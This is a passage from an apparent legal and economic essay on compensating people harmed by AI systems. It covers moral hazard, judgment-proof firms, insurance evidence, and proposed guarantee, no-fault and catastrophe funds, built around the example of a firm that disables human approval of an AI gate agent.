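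The crime victims' scheme should pay her something in either case, since closing a gate on someone to hurt her looks like a crime of violence. But if most of her £400,000 loss is lost earnings, she will bear most of it herself. In the original gate case, where the firm was only careless, she would probably receive nothing from the scheme. A fund that followed *Hardy* and *Gardner* would pay her the full £400,000 in both cases and then recover what it could from the wrongdoer.

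If a gunman plans a shooting with a chatbot, the people he injures could apply to a crime victims' scheme. They would have a weak claim on a fund modelled on the motor bureau, because the AI system did not fire the gun. A pensioner who sends her savings to a fraudster using an AI-cloned voice would get nothing from the British crime scheme, but payment firms must reimburse many such transfers up to £85,000.

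### When the AI contributed enough

Courts have had to decide how large a part the vehicle must play in the harm for motor insurance to cover it. John Worboys, a London taxi driver, drugged and sexually assaulted passengers in his cab. Ten of the women sought compensation from his motor insurer, but in *AXN v Worboys* (2012) the High Court held that their injuries did not arise out of the use of the vehicle. Bevan agrees, since the taxi was only incidental to the assaults. In *Hardy* and the Münster attack, by contrast, the vehicle itself caused the harm.

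A similar line would work for AI in most cases. An AI fund is the natural payer if the system carried out the harmful act, for example by closing the gate, steering a drone into a crowd or breaking into a hospital's computers and changing a patient's dose, and a crime victims' scheme is if the system only gave information or encouragement to the person who carried out the attack. The victim could still sue the developer for negligence, as the families in the shooting cases are doing.

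The main reason for drawing the line here is that the money comes from AI companies and their customers, who can fairly be asked to pay for what AI systems do. If their fund also paid whenever an attacker had consulted a chatbot, it would gradually become general crime insurance, because so many people now use chatbots for all kinds of tasks.

Some cases will be hard to decide. Suppose a man with no scientific training attacks someone with a poison he made by following detailed instructions from an AI system. He may have been unable to do this without the system. A fund could pay in such cases if the AI gave the attacker an ability he could not readily have obtained elsewhere. This would be fairer than considering only who performed the final act, but the AI's contribution would be much harder to prove, and the victim would have the least access to the evidence.

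The victim should not have to wait while the crime victims' scheme and the AI fund argue about who should pay. The scheme could pay its usual amount first, and the fund could add the rest of her loss if it accepted that the system had contributed enough. Legislators would also need to decide whether the state could reclaim its share from the fund. North Rhine-Westphalia told the court that it had only wanted to make compensation faster and easier for the Münster victims, but it still could not recover its money. Another government might be slower to help if it expected the same result.

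## Would guaranteed payment make users and developers careless?

Guaranteed payment need not make anyone more careless, as long as whoever pays the victim can claim the money back from those responsible. Whether or not its victim is paid, a firm with few assets has too little reason to take care, because it cannot lose more than it owns. The greater danger is an insurance policy or fund that also frees the wrongdoer from the debt, at a price that doesn't depend on how the wrongdoer behaves.

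### The case against guaranteeing payment

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Insurance Europe, which represents European insurers, has used this as an argument against compulsory AI cover. It warned that policyholders might take too few precautions because they would expect the insurer to pay anyway.

The objection applies to funds as well as insurance, and to more people than the policyholder. The manager of the gate firm may hesitate to switch off human approval because she can imagine a stranger with a crushed leg and no income. If she knows a fund will compensate the stranger, she has one less reason to hesitate. A victim who has received her full £400,000 has no reason to sue the developer, so the public may never learn that the approval setting was too easy to turn off. A small drop in care matters more when thousands of firms run the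 same agent.

### Why a firm with little money takes too little care

These arguments assume that the firm would be careful if nobody guaranteed payment. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why it often would not be. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if he had caused $30,000 of harm. He therefore has too little reason to make a risky activity safer or to avoid it.

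Suppose that having an employee approve the gate agent's commands costs £3,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a £400,000 injury from 2 percent to 1 percent. The average loss falls from £8,000 a year to £4,000. This saves society more than the precaution costs, so the firm ought to take it.

But the firm has only £50,000 to lose. The precaution would cut its own average loss from £1,000 to £500, so the firm will not spend £3,000 on it. The firm would need assets of about £300,000 for the precaution to pay for itself.

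This calculation assumes that the firm is liable however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that keeps approval on may owe nothing, so the precaution saves it the whole £1,000, and a firm with £150,000 would find it worthwhile. Shavell therefore concludes that the problem is less severe under negligence, although *On the Judgment Proof Problem* ranks the two rules the other way for precautions that require money rather than effort. A firm with £50,000 would not spend £3,000 under either rule.

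Suppose a fund pays the passer-by her £400,000 and then claims the firm's £50,000. Taking care still cuts the firm's average loss from £1,000 to £500, so the firm makes the same decision as before. The only difference is that the fund, rather than the passer-by, bears the other £350,000.

The result depends on the fund pursuing the firm. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau recovers very little of what it pays out, which could mean that uninsured drivers have very little money or that the bureau does not pursue some of them. Only a failure to pursue them would weaken deterrence. If a fund pursued half the firms it could, the gate firm's average saving from taking care would drop from £500 to £250. But an injured person may not bother to sue a firm that can pay only an eighth of her losses, while a fund with its own lawyers might sue routinely. The right comparison is between what the fund collects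 and what victims would have collected on their own, and a recovery rate does not show the second amount.

These calculations don't include the worry about the manager's conscience, but the thought that a victim might go unpaid is unlikely to stop a careless manager or a deliberate attacker. Where money fails to deter, Shavell points to safety regulation and criminal penalties. The threat of prison can deter a manager even if her firm has nothing to lose.

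### What insurance changes

Liability insurers normally pay the victim without asking the policyholder to repay the money. If the premium is also the same for every firm, the gate firm saves nothing by keeping approval on. The firm had already rejected the £3,000 precaution, so insurance doesn't change that decision. But the firm would also reject a £300 alarm that halved the risk, which it would have bought when it stood to save £500.

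The effect is larger for a firm rich enough to pay the full £400,000. Without insurance, spending £3,000 on care saves that firm £4,000, so it takes care. With a flat premium and no recourse, taking care saves it nothing, so it stops. Insurance can therefore reduce care most among firms that were never judgment-proof.

Paying the premium can weaken incentives in a second way. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) describes someone with $200,000 who could be liable for $1 million. If he buys $500,000 of cover for $30,000, an accident would still bankrupt him, but he would have only $170,000 to lose.

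The result reverses if the premium reflects the firm's safeguards. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, a policy that covers the whole loss should cost £8,000 a year without human approval and £4,000 with it. The firm saves £4,000 in premiums by spending £3,000 on human approval, so it takes care, as a firm rich enough to pay for the whole loss would. A claim limited to the firm's £50,000 could not give it the same incentive.

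Such a premium also affects whether the firm uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves it £5,000 a year in wages. An uninsured firm would run the agent without approval, since its own average loss is only £1,000, even though the injuries cost society £8,000. An insured firm would have to pay at least £7,000 for approval and cover together. It would therefore go back to opening the gate by hand, which is the right decision because the agent isn't worth its risks.

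However, the insurer must know what the firm is doing. Suppose the firm promises to keep approval on, pays the £4,000 premium and then switches approval off, saving £3,000 in staff time. After an accident, the insurer would pay the passer-by and take the firm's remaining £46,000. But a 2 percent chance of losing £46,000 costs the firm only £920 on average, so it still gains by cheating. Recourse after the accident is too weak to make a poor firm keep the condition, so the insurer has to catch the breach beforehand.

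Shavell's 1986 article suggests that insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. An AI agent falls between the two. An insurer could check the agent's records every week to see whether a person approved each command, while motor insurers in 1986 had no comparable way to check a driver's attention. The insurer could not tell from the records whether the employee looked at the gate before clicking, although a long run of approvals, each given within half a second, would suggest that the employee had not.

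If insurers cannot check, the law could require anyone running such an agent to own at least £400,000. Shavell's later article shows that this kind of minimum-asset rule can work better than compulsory insurance in that case, because it doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care. But it would shut out every small firm, including careful ones that could easily afford the £4,000 average cost of their accidents. Compulsory insurance would shut out fewer firms, but it could still shut out some that should use an agent. Suppose an agent is worth £10,000 a year to a firm, and approval and the remaining injuries would cost only £7,000. An insurer that knew little about AI and charged £15,000 would stop the firm from using it.

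### When the developer bears the loss

Suppose the developer could lock the approval setting on and check the records for £1,000 a year. Suppose also that the law makes the developer pay the passer-by and lets it recover the firm's £50,000. Enforcing the condition would cut the developer's average loss from £7,000 to £3,500, so the developer would spend £1,000 to save £3,500. The firm would then have to pay for approval or stop using the agent.

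This prevents the accident more effectively than a claim against the firm, but on these figures society only breaks even, because the developer spends £1,000 and the firm £3,000 to avoid £4,000 of injuries. Enforcement becomes worthwhile if it costs the developer less than £1,000, which is plausible when a developer can write the lock once and use it for thousands of customers.

According to Shavell, making a second party liable reduces risk to the extent that this party has assets at stake and can control the person who causes the harm. A developer that hosts the agent on its own servers may have both the assets and the control. A developer that has published the model's weights lacks that control, so liability could affect whether it published the next model, but not whether the gate firm kept approval turned on.

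A fund could make developers careless if it replaced their liability and charged them all at the same rate. A developer that paid a tenth of the levy would save only £350 by enforcing approval for the gate firm, because its competitors would receive the rest of the saving. The fund therefore needs a right to recover money from a developer whose defective product contributed to the injury. That right would also address the worry about lawsuits that never happen, because the fund would take over the passer-by's claim and, unlike her, could afford to demand records.

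The table compares the arrangements. "Saving" is the fall in the decision-maker's own average yearly loss if approval stays on.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Saving | Cost to that party | Does approval stay on? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Passer-by gets only the firm's £50,000 | Firm | £500 | £3,000 | No |
| Fund pays her and claims the firm's £50,000 | Firm | £500 | £3,000 | No |
| Insurer pays, with a flat premium and no recourse | Firm | £0 | £3,000 | No |
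| Insurer pays and can price the safeguard | Firm | £4,000 | £3,000 | Yes |
| Developer pays and claims the firm's £50,000 | Developer | £3,500 | £1,000 | Yes |
| Fund pays, claims the firm's £50,000 and charges developers by market share | Developer with a tenth of the market | £350 | £1,000 | No |

### Evidence from the roads

The best-known test of moral hazard in motor insurance is by Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*. They used data from all 50 American states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory.

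Cohen and Dehejia looked at changes in the share of uninsured drivers that resulted from the new laws. Just comparing places with more and fewer uninsured drivers would be misleading, because dangerous roads may lead people to buy insurance. The study left out states and years with no-fault rules, which limit an injured person's right to sue, or with similar "add-on" schemes. It also controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year.

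In the working-paper version, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) estimated that compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent. Each one-point drop in that share led to about 2 percent more road deaths. In a separate comparison, they found that no-fault limits on lawsuits raised deaths by about 6 percent.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Together, the first two imply that a typical compulsory insurance law raised deaths by around 5 percent. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, the results were "somewhat equivocal", with deaths falling in one version of the analysis and rising in another, neither by a statistically significant amount. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once being uninsured was illegal, which offset some of the harm. The main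 estimate was also not statistically significant when they looked only at the four years around each law, though this left them with a third of the data. Nobody counts uninsured drivers directly, so the study relied on an estimate from insurance claims.

Cohen and Dehejia review other studies of no-fault laws, which had conflicting results. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that the laws increased deaths, a 1986 reanalysis with more years of data found the opposite, and two other studies found no significant effect. *On the Road Again* offers more recent support for moral hazard. It looks at how much cover drivers had to buy rather than whether they had to buy any, and finds that between 1982 and 2006, states that raised their minimum tended to have higher death rates.

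Some people probably drive less carefully when they are insured, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It could be larger for AI, because a careless driver may be killed in the crash, while the manager of the gate firm is in no physical danger.

Both studies, however, concern drivers whom insurance relieved of a debt. A motor bureau pays the victims of *uninsured* drivers, who still owe the money. Neither study tested whether having a bureau makes those drivers more careless. Under the model above, they have no financial reason to be, as long as the bureau pursues them for the debt.

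### Evidence from fuel tanks and oil wells

Research on pollution provides a closer match for firms that cannot pay. Michigan once had a public fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations. It then closed the fund and left owners to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, the state avoided roughly $400 million in costs.

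The insurers charged according to risk, so owners had a reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. Government funds rarely charge this way. The study is a serious reason for caution about financing an AI fund with a flat levy, but it is not evidence against paying victims as such, because the Michigan fund paid a bill that the tank owner would otherwise have paid (the third row of the table).

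A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas firms to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers based premiums on each firm's finances and safety record, according to an American Economic Association summary of the research. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms caused substantially less environmental harm after the change and also produced less, while larger firms with better records took over most of that production. Shavell's theory predicts this result. Some small firms had been profitable only because others bore the cost of their accidents.

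Fines would probably not have worked as well. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) points out that small firms can escape fines by declaring bankruptcy, just as they escape damages.

AI insurers may struggle to achieve the same results for now. Fuel tank insurers can ask how old a tank is and learn from decades of leaks. Insurance Europe argues that compulsory insurance works only where there are enough data, competition, willing insurers and reinsurance (insurance for insurers), and says AI meets none of these conditions. It adds that there is no register of AI operators, as there is for vehicles, so the authorities might not know who is supposed to be insured.

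These objections are stronger than moral hazard, but they apply unevenly. Machines that open gates injured people long before AI ran them, so insurers know roughly what such an injury costs. They don't yet have a record of how often the agent makes mistakes. Weil and colleagues suggest linking premiums to safety standards and certification, which would give insurers something to price while that record builds up.

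### Who ought to pay?

Even if a fund had no effect on anyone's behaviour, somebody would have to finance it. Three views about fairness lead to different answers.

**Careful users should not pay for rule-breakers.** Suppose 10,000 firms use gate agents and one in 100 switches approval off. Those 100 firms will injure about two people a year and leave £700,000 in compensation unpaid, or £70 for every firm in the market. The sum is small, but a careful firm has good reason to object, because it already spends £3,000 a year on approval, competes with firms that don't, and would then help compensate their victims.

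The best reply to the careful firm's grievance is the argument that supports the motor bureau's levy. Once the rule-breaker's money has run out, either each user pays £70 or the passer-by loses £350,000. The grievance is a good reason to pursue rule-breakers and give careful firms a discount, but it does not justify leaving the whole loss with someone who never used the product.

**Those who profit from a risky activity should bear its unavoidable losses.** Lawyers call this principle enterprise liability. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some valves on the dry dock where it was being repaired, and part of the dock sank. Although the sailor had no right to touch the valves, an American appeal court held the government liable as his employer, reasoning that an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that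 are "characteristic of its activities".

Users who switch off tedious safeguards are arguably as characteristic of the AI business as drunken sailors are of shipping. If so, developers and users should treat the resulting injuries as a cost of the product. Relatedly, Weil and colleagues say insurance can narrow the gap between AI's winners and losers.

However, the winners include many people outside the industry, such as patients who benefit from a drug that an AI system finds. This is an argument for taxpayers to contribute. It is weaker for the gate, where the benefit is a lower wage bill and goes mostly to the firm and its customers. They would pay through the price of the agent, roughly in proportion to how much they use it.

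**The wrongdoer alone owes the debt.** This view, known as corrective justice, goes back to Aristotle. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib, its best-known modern defender in tort law, argues that liability links a particular wrongdoer to the particular person who suffered the wrong. On this view, the gate firm owes the passer-by £400,000 because it wronged her, and the other 9,999 firms owe her nothing. A fund that simply paid her might also seem to treat her as unlucky, when somebody had wronged her.

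Recourse answers much of this objection, because the firm still owes the full amount, but to whoever compensated the passer-by. A theory of what the firm owes also doesn't explain why nobody else may help. Most people accept liability insurance, under which an insurer that did nothing wrong pays the debt. Without a fund or an insurer, the passer-by would have a just claim to £350,000 that nobody could pay.

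The philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a deeper problem in his essay *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995). He imagined two equally careless drivers, one of whom happens to injure someone and owes a fortune while the other owes nothing. In an average year, 98 of the 100 rule-breaking gate firms would owe nothing, like the second driver. A fund could instead charge all 100. If inspectors caught every firm that switched approval off, a penalty of £7,000 each would cover the whole £700,000. Careful firms would pay nothing, and breaking the rule would cost more than the £3,000 it saved. If inspectors caught only half, the penalty would have to be £14,000, and a levy would still have to cover firms that could not pay it.

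### When should cover be compulsory?

Moral hazard and the cost to careful users are both reasons not to require insurance for every use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, Faure and Li (2022) propose that the law require financial cover only where an activity could cause serious damage and the person liable might be unable to pay for it.

They devised the test in response to a European Parliament proposal to require insurance for operators of all "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk for reasons unrelated to bankruptcy. The EU's AI Act puts software for choosing job applicants in that category because of the threat to people's dignity and rights, but Faure and Li doubt that claims over such harm would bankrupt an employer. They contrast this with a robot waiter. The restaurant can probably pay if the robot drops a plate on a customer's expensive dress,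 but may not be able to if it burns several customers.

The gate firm meets both parts of the test, because it could cause a £400,000 injury but has only £50,000. A supermarket chain running the same agent meets only the first. The need for cover therefore depends on the user's assets as much as on the technology, which looks awkward for a law about AI. Faure and Li propose requiring proof that the money is available, but not requiring that it come from insurance. The chain could set aside reserves or provide a bank guarantee, as large oil companies do. The gate firm could buy a policy or join a pool of similar firms that share losses and check on one another.

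Allowing these alternatives also matters because, if only insurance counted, insurers could in effect ban an AI system by refusing to cover it. Faure and Li would also place the duty on one party that controls the activity, as motor law does, since making the developer, the operator and everyone in between buy cover for the same accident would waste money. They accept that a guarantee fund may still be needed when nobody can identify the system that caused the harm.

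The weak point of their proposal is that lawmakers would have to wait for proof that a particular use of AI could cause ruinous losses. With a new technology, that proof may come only after people have been injured and left unpaid. Lawmakers need not wait for a history of AI accidents in the case of machinery, because they already know how badly a powered gate can hurt someone and can find out how much money the firms that run such gates usually have.

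## What funds for uncompensated AI harm have been proposed?

Since 2017, legislators and researchers have proposed about ten funds to pay victims of AI harm whom neither liability law nor insurance compensates. None appears to be in operation. The proposals fall into three kinds: guarantee funds like the motor bureaus, no-fault funds, and catastrophe backstops, which would pay for disasters that cost more than a single AI company owns.

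Hardly any of the proposals cover a user who broke the deployment conditions, although a proposal's other features sometimes imply how it would treat such a case. A guarantee fund would best suit the passer-by in the gate case, if the law also required firms to insure their AI agents.

### Guarantee funds modelled on motor insurance

An early proposal, the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, with a fund to pay for damage that no policy covered. Parliament left open whether to have a single fund for all "smart autonomous robots" or one for each category. Contributors might pay once, when a robot went on sale, or regularly during its working life. Each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund, so anyone who dealt with it could look up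 the fund's terms.

Parliament also suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund, an incentive that motor bureaus do not offer. This could leave a bystander with less compensation. If the law capped a wealthy developer's liability at £100,000, the passer-by would recover less than her full loss unless the fund paid the other £300,000. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed such a fund.

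In Key Finding 34 of its 2019 report, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies supported funds for victims who are legally entitled to compensation "but whose claims cannot be satisfied". The group thought that new funds would be unnecessary if liability law worked properly, with two exceptions. It suggested a scheme for people seriously injured through cybercrime, and it said that wherever the law makes insurance compulsory, there should also be a fund for damage by "an unidentified or uninsured technology". It modelled the second fund on Article 10 of the Motor Insurance Directive, the rule behind the EU's motor bureaus.

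The victim would still have to show that somebody was liable, but the group's other recommendations would make this easier. The group recommended strict liability for operating technology that may typically cause significant harm in non-private places, such as a robot on a public street. The liable "operator" would be whoever had more control over the risk, which could be the firm using the system or a company providing continuous backend support. If the gate firm were the operator, the passer-by would not need to prove that switching off human approval was careless.

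The Expert Group did not specify who should pay into the fund or whether the fund should have recourse, but it recommended that a compulsory insurer have recourse against the wrongdoer and would presumably have wanted the same for a fund. It also did not discuss users who break conditions, and its wording could cause trouble in two situations. If an insurer refuses to pay because of a broken condition, the agent still has a policy and arguably isn't "uninsured". Britain's motor bureau made much the same argument in *Colley* and lost. If someone with a false account closes the gate, investigators may know which AI system he used but not who he was, so a fund for AI would need to cover unidentified users as well as unidentified technology.

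Some legal scholars thought the group had given funds too small a role. They pointed out that compulsory insurance can fail when a technology's risks are very large or hard to calculate, or when it has too few users to share the cost. A no-fault fund financed by taxes or subsidies might work better in those cases and could also pay small claims that are not worth a lawsuit. This criticism has some merit for AI, because the group's fund for uninsured technology would exist only alongside compulsory insurance.

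### How the EU's plans for AI liability ended

In October 2020, the European Parliament adopted a draft regulation on AI liability. It would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and required them to carry insurance. By then Parliament had become much less keen on funds. Faure and Li quote its view that a compensation mechanism "funded with public money" was the wrong way to fill gaps in insurance. Parliament accepted special funds only in exceptional cases, such as harm from a system not yet classified as high-risk and therefore uninsured.

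Under the draft, operators of AI systems outside the high-risk category would normally have been liable only if they were at fault. But one clause would have made them pay for harm caused by a third party who interfered with the system, if that person was "untraceable or impecunious". The clause would not have helped the passer-by, because in her case the operator is the wrongdoer and has no money.

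Faure and Li criticise Parliament for considering only insurance. International conventions on nuclear accidents, for example, also accept other kinds of financial security. Shipowners cover one another's liabilities through mutual associations called Protection and Indemnity Clubs, and hospitals could share the risk of errors by diagnostic AI in a similar way. But such a pool covers only its members. A firm that breaks the conditions of use for its AI may also break the pool's rules or never join, so victims would still need a guarantee fund.

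Faure and Li are unusual in mentioning a user's breach. In their example of a robot waiter, the restaurant might ignore explicit instructions or use the robot for an unintended purpose. The restaurant, rather than the software developer, could then be liable, which gives it a reason to buy insurance. The example concerns who needs insurance and does not settle whether an insurer could refuse to pay because the restaurant had ignored the instructions.

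The Commission did not take up Parliament's plan. The AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022, did not include strict liability. It also had no compulsory insurance or fund, so a victim who won in court could still have gone unpaid if the defendant had no money. The directive was meant to help victims prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI output that caused the damage, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission would have reviewed the need for strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after countries had put the directive into national law.

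Insurers opposed even this proposal. In January 2025 Insurance Europe called on the Commission to withdraw it, arguing that it overlapped with the new Product Liability Directive and would encourage litigation. It also insisted that insurers must remain free to decide which AI risks to cover "and on what terms", which would presumably let them exclude users who break the rules. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, wanted instead to turn it into a regulation that would apply uniformly across the EU.

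In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. The withdrawal also ended the planned review of compulsory insurance. Without compulsory insurance, there is no obvious group of insurers to charge for a fund of the kind that the Expert Group recommended.

### The option in the new Product Liability Directive

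EU law now allows countries to use compensation schemes but does not require them to. Article 8 of Directive 2024/2853 applies when victims cannot obtain compensation because no business is liable under the directive, or because the liable businesses are insolvent or no longer exist. Countries may then use existing schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, "preferably not funded by public revenues". The directive does not set the amount of compensation or give a scheme a right of recourse, so each country would have to decide both.

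A country that does nothing still complies, and no country appears to have used this provision to create a fund for AI harm.

The provision covers only damage from defective products. It could help the passer-by if a defective agent closed the gate and the developer had gone bankrupt, but not if the agent was safe and the firm alone was to blame. A user's breach therefore affects coverage indirectly, because the more fully it seems to explain the accident, the harder it is to show that the product was defective. The directive does not appear to stop a country from setting up a broader fund that also compensates people harmed by users who cannot pay.

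### No-fault funds

A victim claiming from a no-fault fund must show that the fund covers her kind of injury and that the activity in question caused it. The usual American model is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s, according to Haykel. A tax on vaccines pays for it.

**Self-driving cars.** In *Compensation at the Crossroads*, Pearl (2018) proposed a similar fund for people injured or killed by fully autonomous cars in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, would run the fund. A tax split between the buyer and seller of each car would finance it. The fund would not cover property damage.

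Under Pearl's plan, every victim would first have to file a claim with the fund, which would make her an offer. She could reject the offer and sue. If she accepted it, she would give up her right to sue the car's manufacturer, designer or programmer, but could still sue anyone else who contributed to the crash, such as another driver. The fund would cover economic losses. Pearl left its administrators to decide how to handle claims for pain and suffering, noting that the vaccine programme caps such payments at $250,000.

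Pearl estimated that claims would cost around $2 billion a year. To cover this, the tax would have to be about $270 per car if Americans bought 7.4 million autonomous cars a year, as one forecast expected for 2040, or $800 if they bought 2.5 million. Pearl called the calculations "extremely speculative", and the lower sales figure was for 2020, when ordinary buyers could not get a fully autonomous car. But a smaller market would also have fewer crashes, so poor sales would not necessarily make the tax unaffordable.

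Manufacturers could choose whether to join Pearl's proposed fund. Those that joined would have to share safety data with NHTSA and fix the design problems it identified. Pearl relies on these requirements, rather than on recourse, to keep manufacturers careful. Victims of a manufacturer that had not joined could only sue it. A motor bureau, by contrast, exists largely to compensate victims of uninsured drivers.

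Pearl does not discuss owners who break a manufacturer's conditions, but would exclude partly autonomous cars from the fund because their crashes are more likely to result from a driver's inattention or error. By the same reasoning, a fund for AI agents might exclude any agent whose commands a person is supposed to approve. The passer-by could reply that nobody was approving commands when the gate closed, so the agent was fully autonomous in practice. The fund's drafters would need to decide whether to classify a system by how its developer meant people to use it or by how the user actually ran it.

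**Unforeseeable failures.** *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) addresses a different gap. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some machine-learning systems fail in ways that are very hard to anticipate. In one experiment, researchers trained a system on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. It learned to distinguish them by the snow, so it classified a husky in a snowy picture as a wolf.

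Proposed "AI guarantee schemes" would compensate people who cannot establish liability because a failure or its consequences were unforeseeable. The schemes could also pay when a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. AI companies would probably have to join, and would pay in advance according to the risk they posed. Taxpayers and users would not normally contribute. Each sector would have its own scheme within an existing regulator. Claimants who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

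The AI guarantee schemes proposed by Erdélyi and Erdélyi are closer to no-fault funds than to guarantee funds. The idea comes from finance, where guarantee schemes repay depositors if their bank fails. Those depositors, like the passer-by, have a good claim against somebody who cannot pay it. But the AI schemes are mainly for people with no good claim against anyone. An accident after a firm switches off human approval is highly foreseeable, so a scheme might turn the passer-by away because her legal case is too strong. She could point to the proposal's broader aim of paying claims that litigation cannot realistically satisfy, but the proposal does not list a user's insolvency among the grounds for payment.

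Erdélyi and Erdélyi also point out that a no-fault insurer with recourse against wrongdoers would have to investigate who caused the harm, which takes up some of the time and money that a no-fault system is supposed to save.

**High-risk AI in the EU.** A fund proposed in 2024 would be tied to the EU's AI Act and would pay for death, physical injury and mental injury from any high-risk AI system, without requiring the victim to prove a defect. The system's provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, would finance the fund. If the provider was outside the EU, the distributor would pay. One assessor would decide simple claims, and a panel of three would decide complicated ones. Courts would still handle claims for damaged property. The proposal leaves open whether the fund should be able to recover its payments from those responsible for the harm.

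A user's breach is not part of the test for payment, so in principle it would not affect whether the victim is paid. But it could affect whether the fund covers the system. A general-purpose agent does not become high-risk just because someone connects it to a gate. If the new use did make it high-risk, Article 25 of the AI Act would treat the user who changed its purpose as its provider. A firm that broke a ban on controlling machinery might therefore owe contributions to the fund without knowing it. The fund would need a rule on whether to pay victims of firms that had not contributed, as motor bureaus do for victims of uninsured drivers.

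Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposed that the state compensate people harmed in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test new technology under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with temporary exemptions from the rules. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a product defect. The companies usually remain liable for harm to outsiders, but some are too small to pay for it. Tran argues that the state should share responsibility for the harm because it helps create the risk by designing and supervising the experiment.

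Tran leaves two questions for later work, namely whether the scheme would replace lawsuits and how governments and companies should divide the cost. The paper does not cover recourse or what happens when a company breaks the sandbox's rules. The argument for public money is weaker when a company breaks the rules, because the state never approved what the company did, though the victim could answer that the regulator was supposed to be watching.

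Haykel suggests beginning with small funds in areas where the risks are relatively clear. One might cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount made by AI financial agents. Meanwhile, government could collect reports of AI incidents so that later funds would have data for setting their charges. Haykel warns that if joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid subsidising riskier competitors.

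Haykel also describes how a fund can pay victims quickly and then try to recover the money from whoever caused the harm. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does this when a polluter cannot or will not pay. An AI fund that worked this way would not need to make victims give up their claims in exchange for payment, since it could pursue those claims itself.

**All accidents.** New Zealand's no-fault scheme would already cover the gate accident. Since 1974 it has compensated people injured in almost every kind of accident, using levies on employers, workers and vehicle users as well as taxes. A New Zealander crushed by an AI-operated gate could claim even if nobody found out who was running the agent, and the user's breach would not matter. In return, she would lose the right to sue for compensatory damages. The scheme normally replaces only 80 percent of lost earnings, so she could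 still have a substantial loss.

### Backstops for catastrophes

Other proposals start from the worry that an AI disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure the developers of the most powerful models. Any developer training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the risk, which is hard to estimate for a disaster that has never happened.

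Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. An answer earns a higher score if it is more common than the experts predicted. Suppose they predict on average that 20 percent will call a disaster likely, and 30 percent do. The basic score for "likely" is the logarithm of 30/20, which is positive, and the score for "unlikely" is the logarithm of 70/80, which is negative. In theory, an expert who expects enough of the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

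Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and making sure most of the experts are independent.

This plan is mainly meant to make developers more careful, and its provision for compensating victims is much less developed. Trout sets out no procedure for claims and recommends spending the fees on AI safety research, so the government would have to find the money for compensation elsewhere. Trout accepts that no government could pay after an existential disaster. Trout does not discuss a user's breach of the conditions of use, but believes developers should be strictly and exclusively liable for these risks. If the law adopted that view, a breach would probably not defeat a victim's claim against the developer, though the victim would have no claim against the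 user.

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other leading companies would pay the rest in proportion to their own riskiness. A formula would estimate each company's riskiness from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. Suppose a court awarded $100 billion and the liable company could pay only $30 billion. A competitor that accounted for a fifth of the other companies' combined risk would owe $14 billion of the remaining $70 billion. Friedman expects this liability to lead companies to monitor one another and share safety tools.

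The scheme resembles American insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of a competitor that has failed. The simplest design would make the liable company spend everything it has before the others pay anything. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or put the company's technology into less scrupulous hands. Alternatively, the others could contribute above a fixed amount, perhaps as a loan that the liable company must repay.

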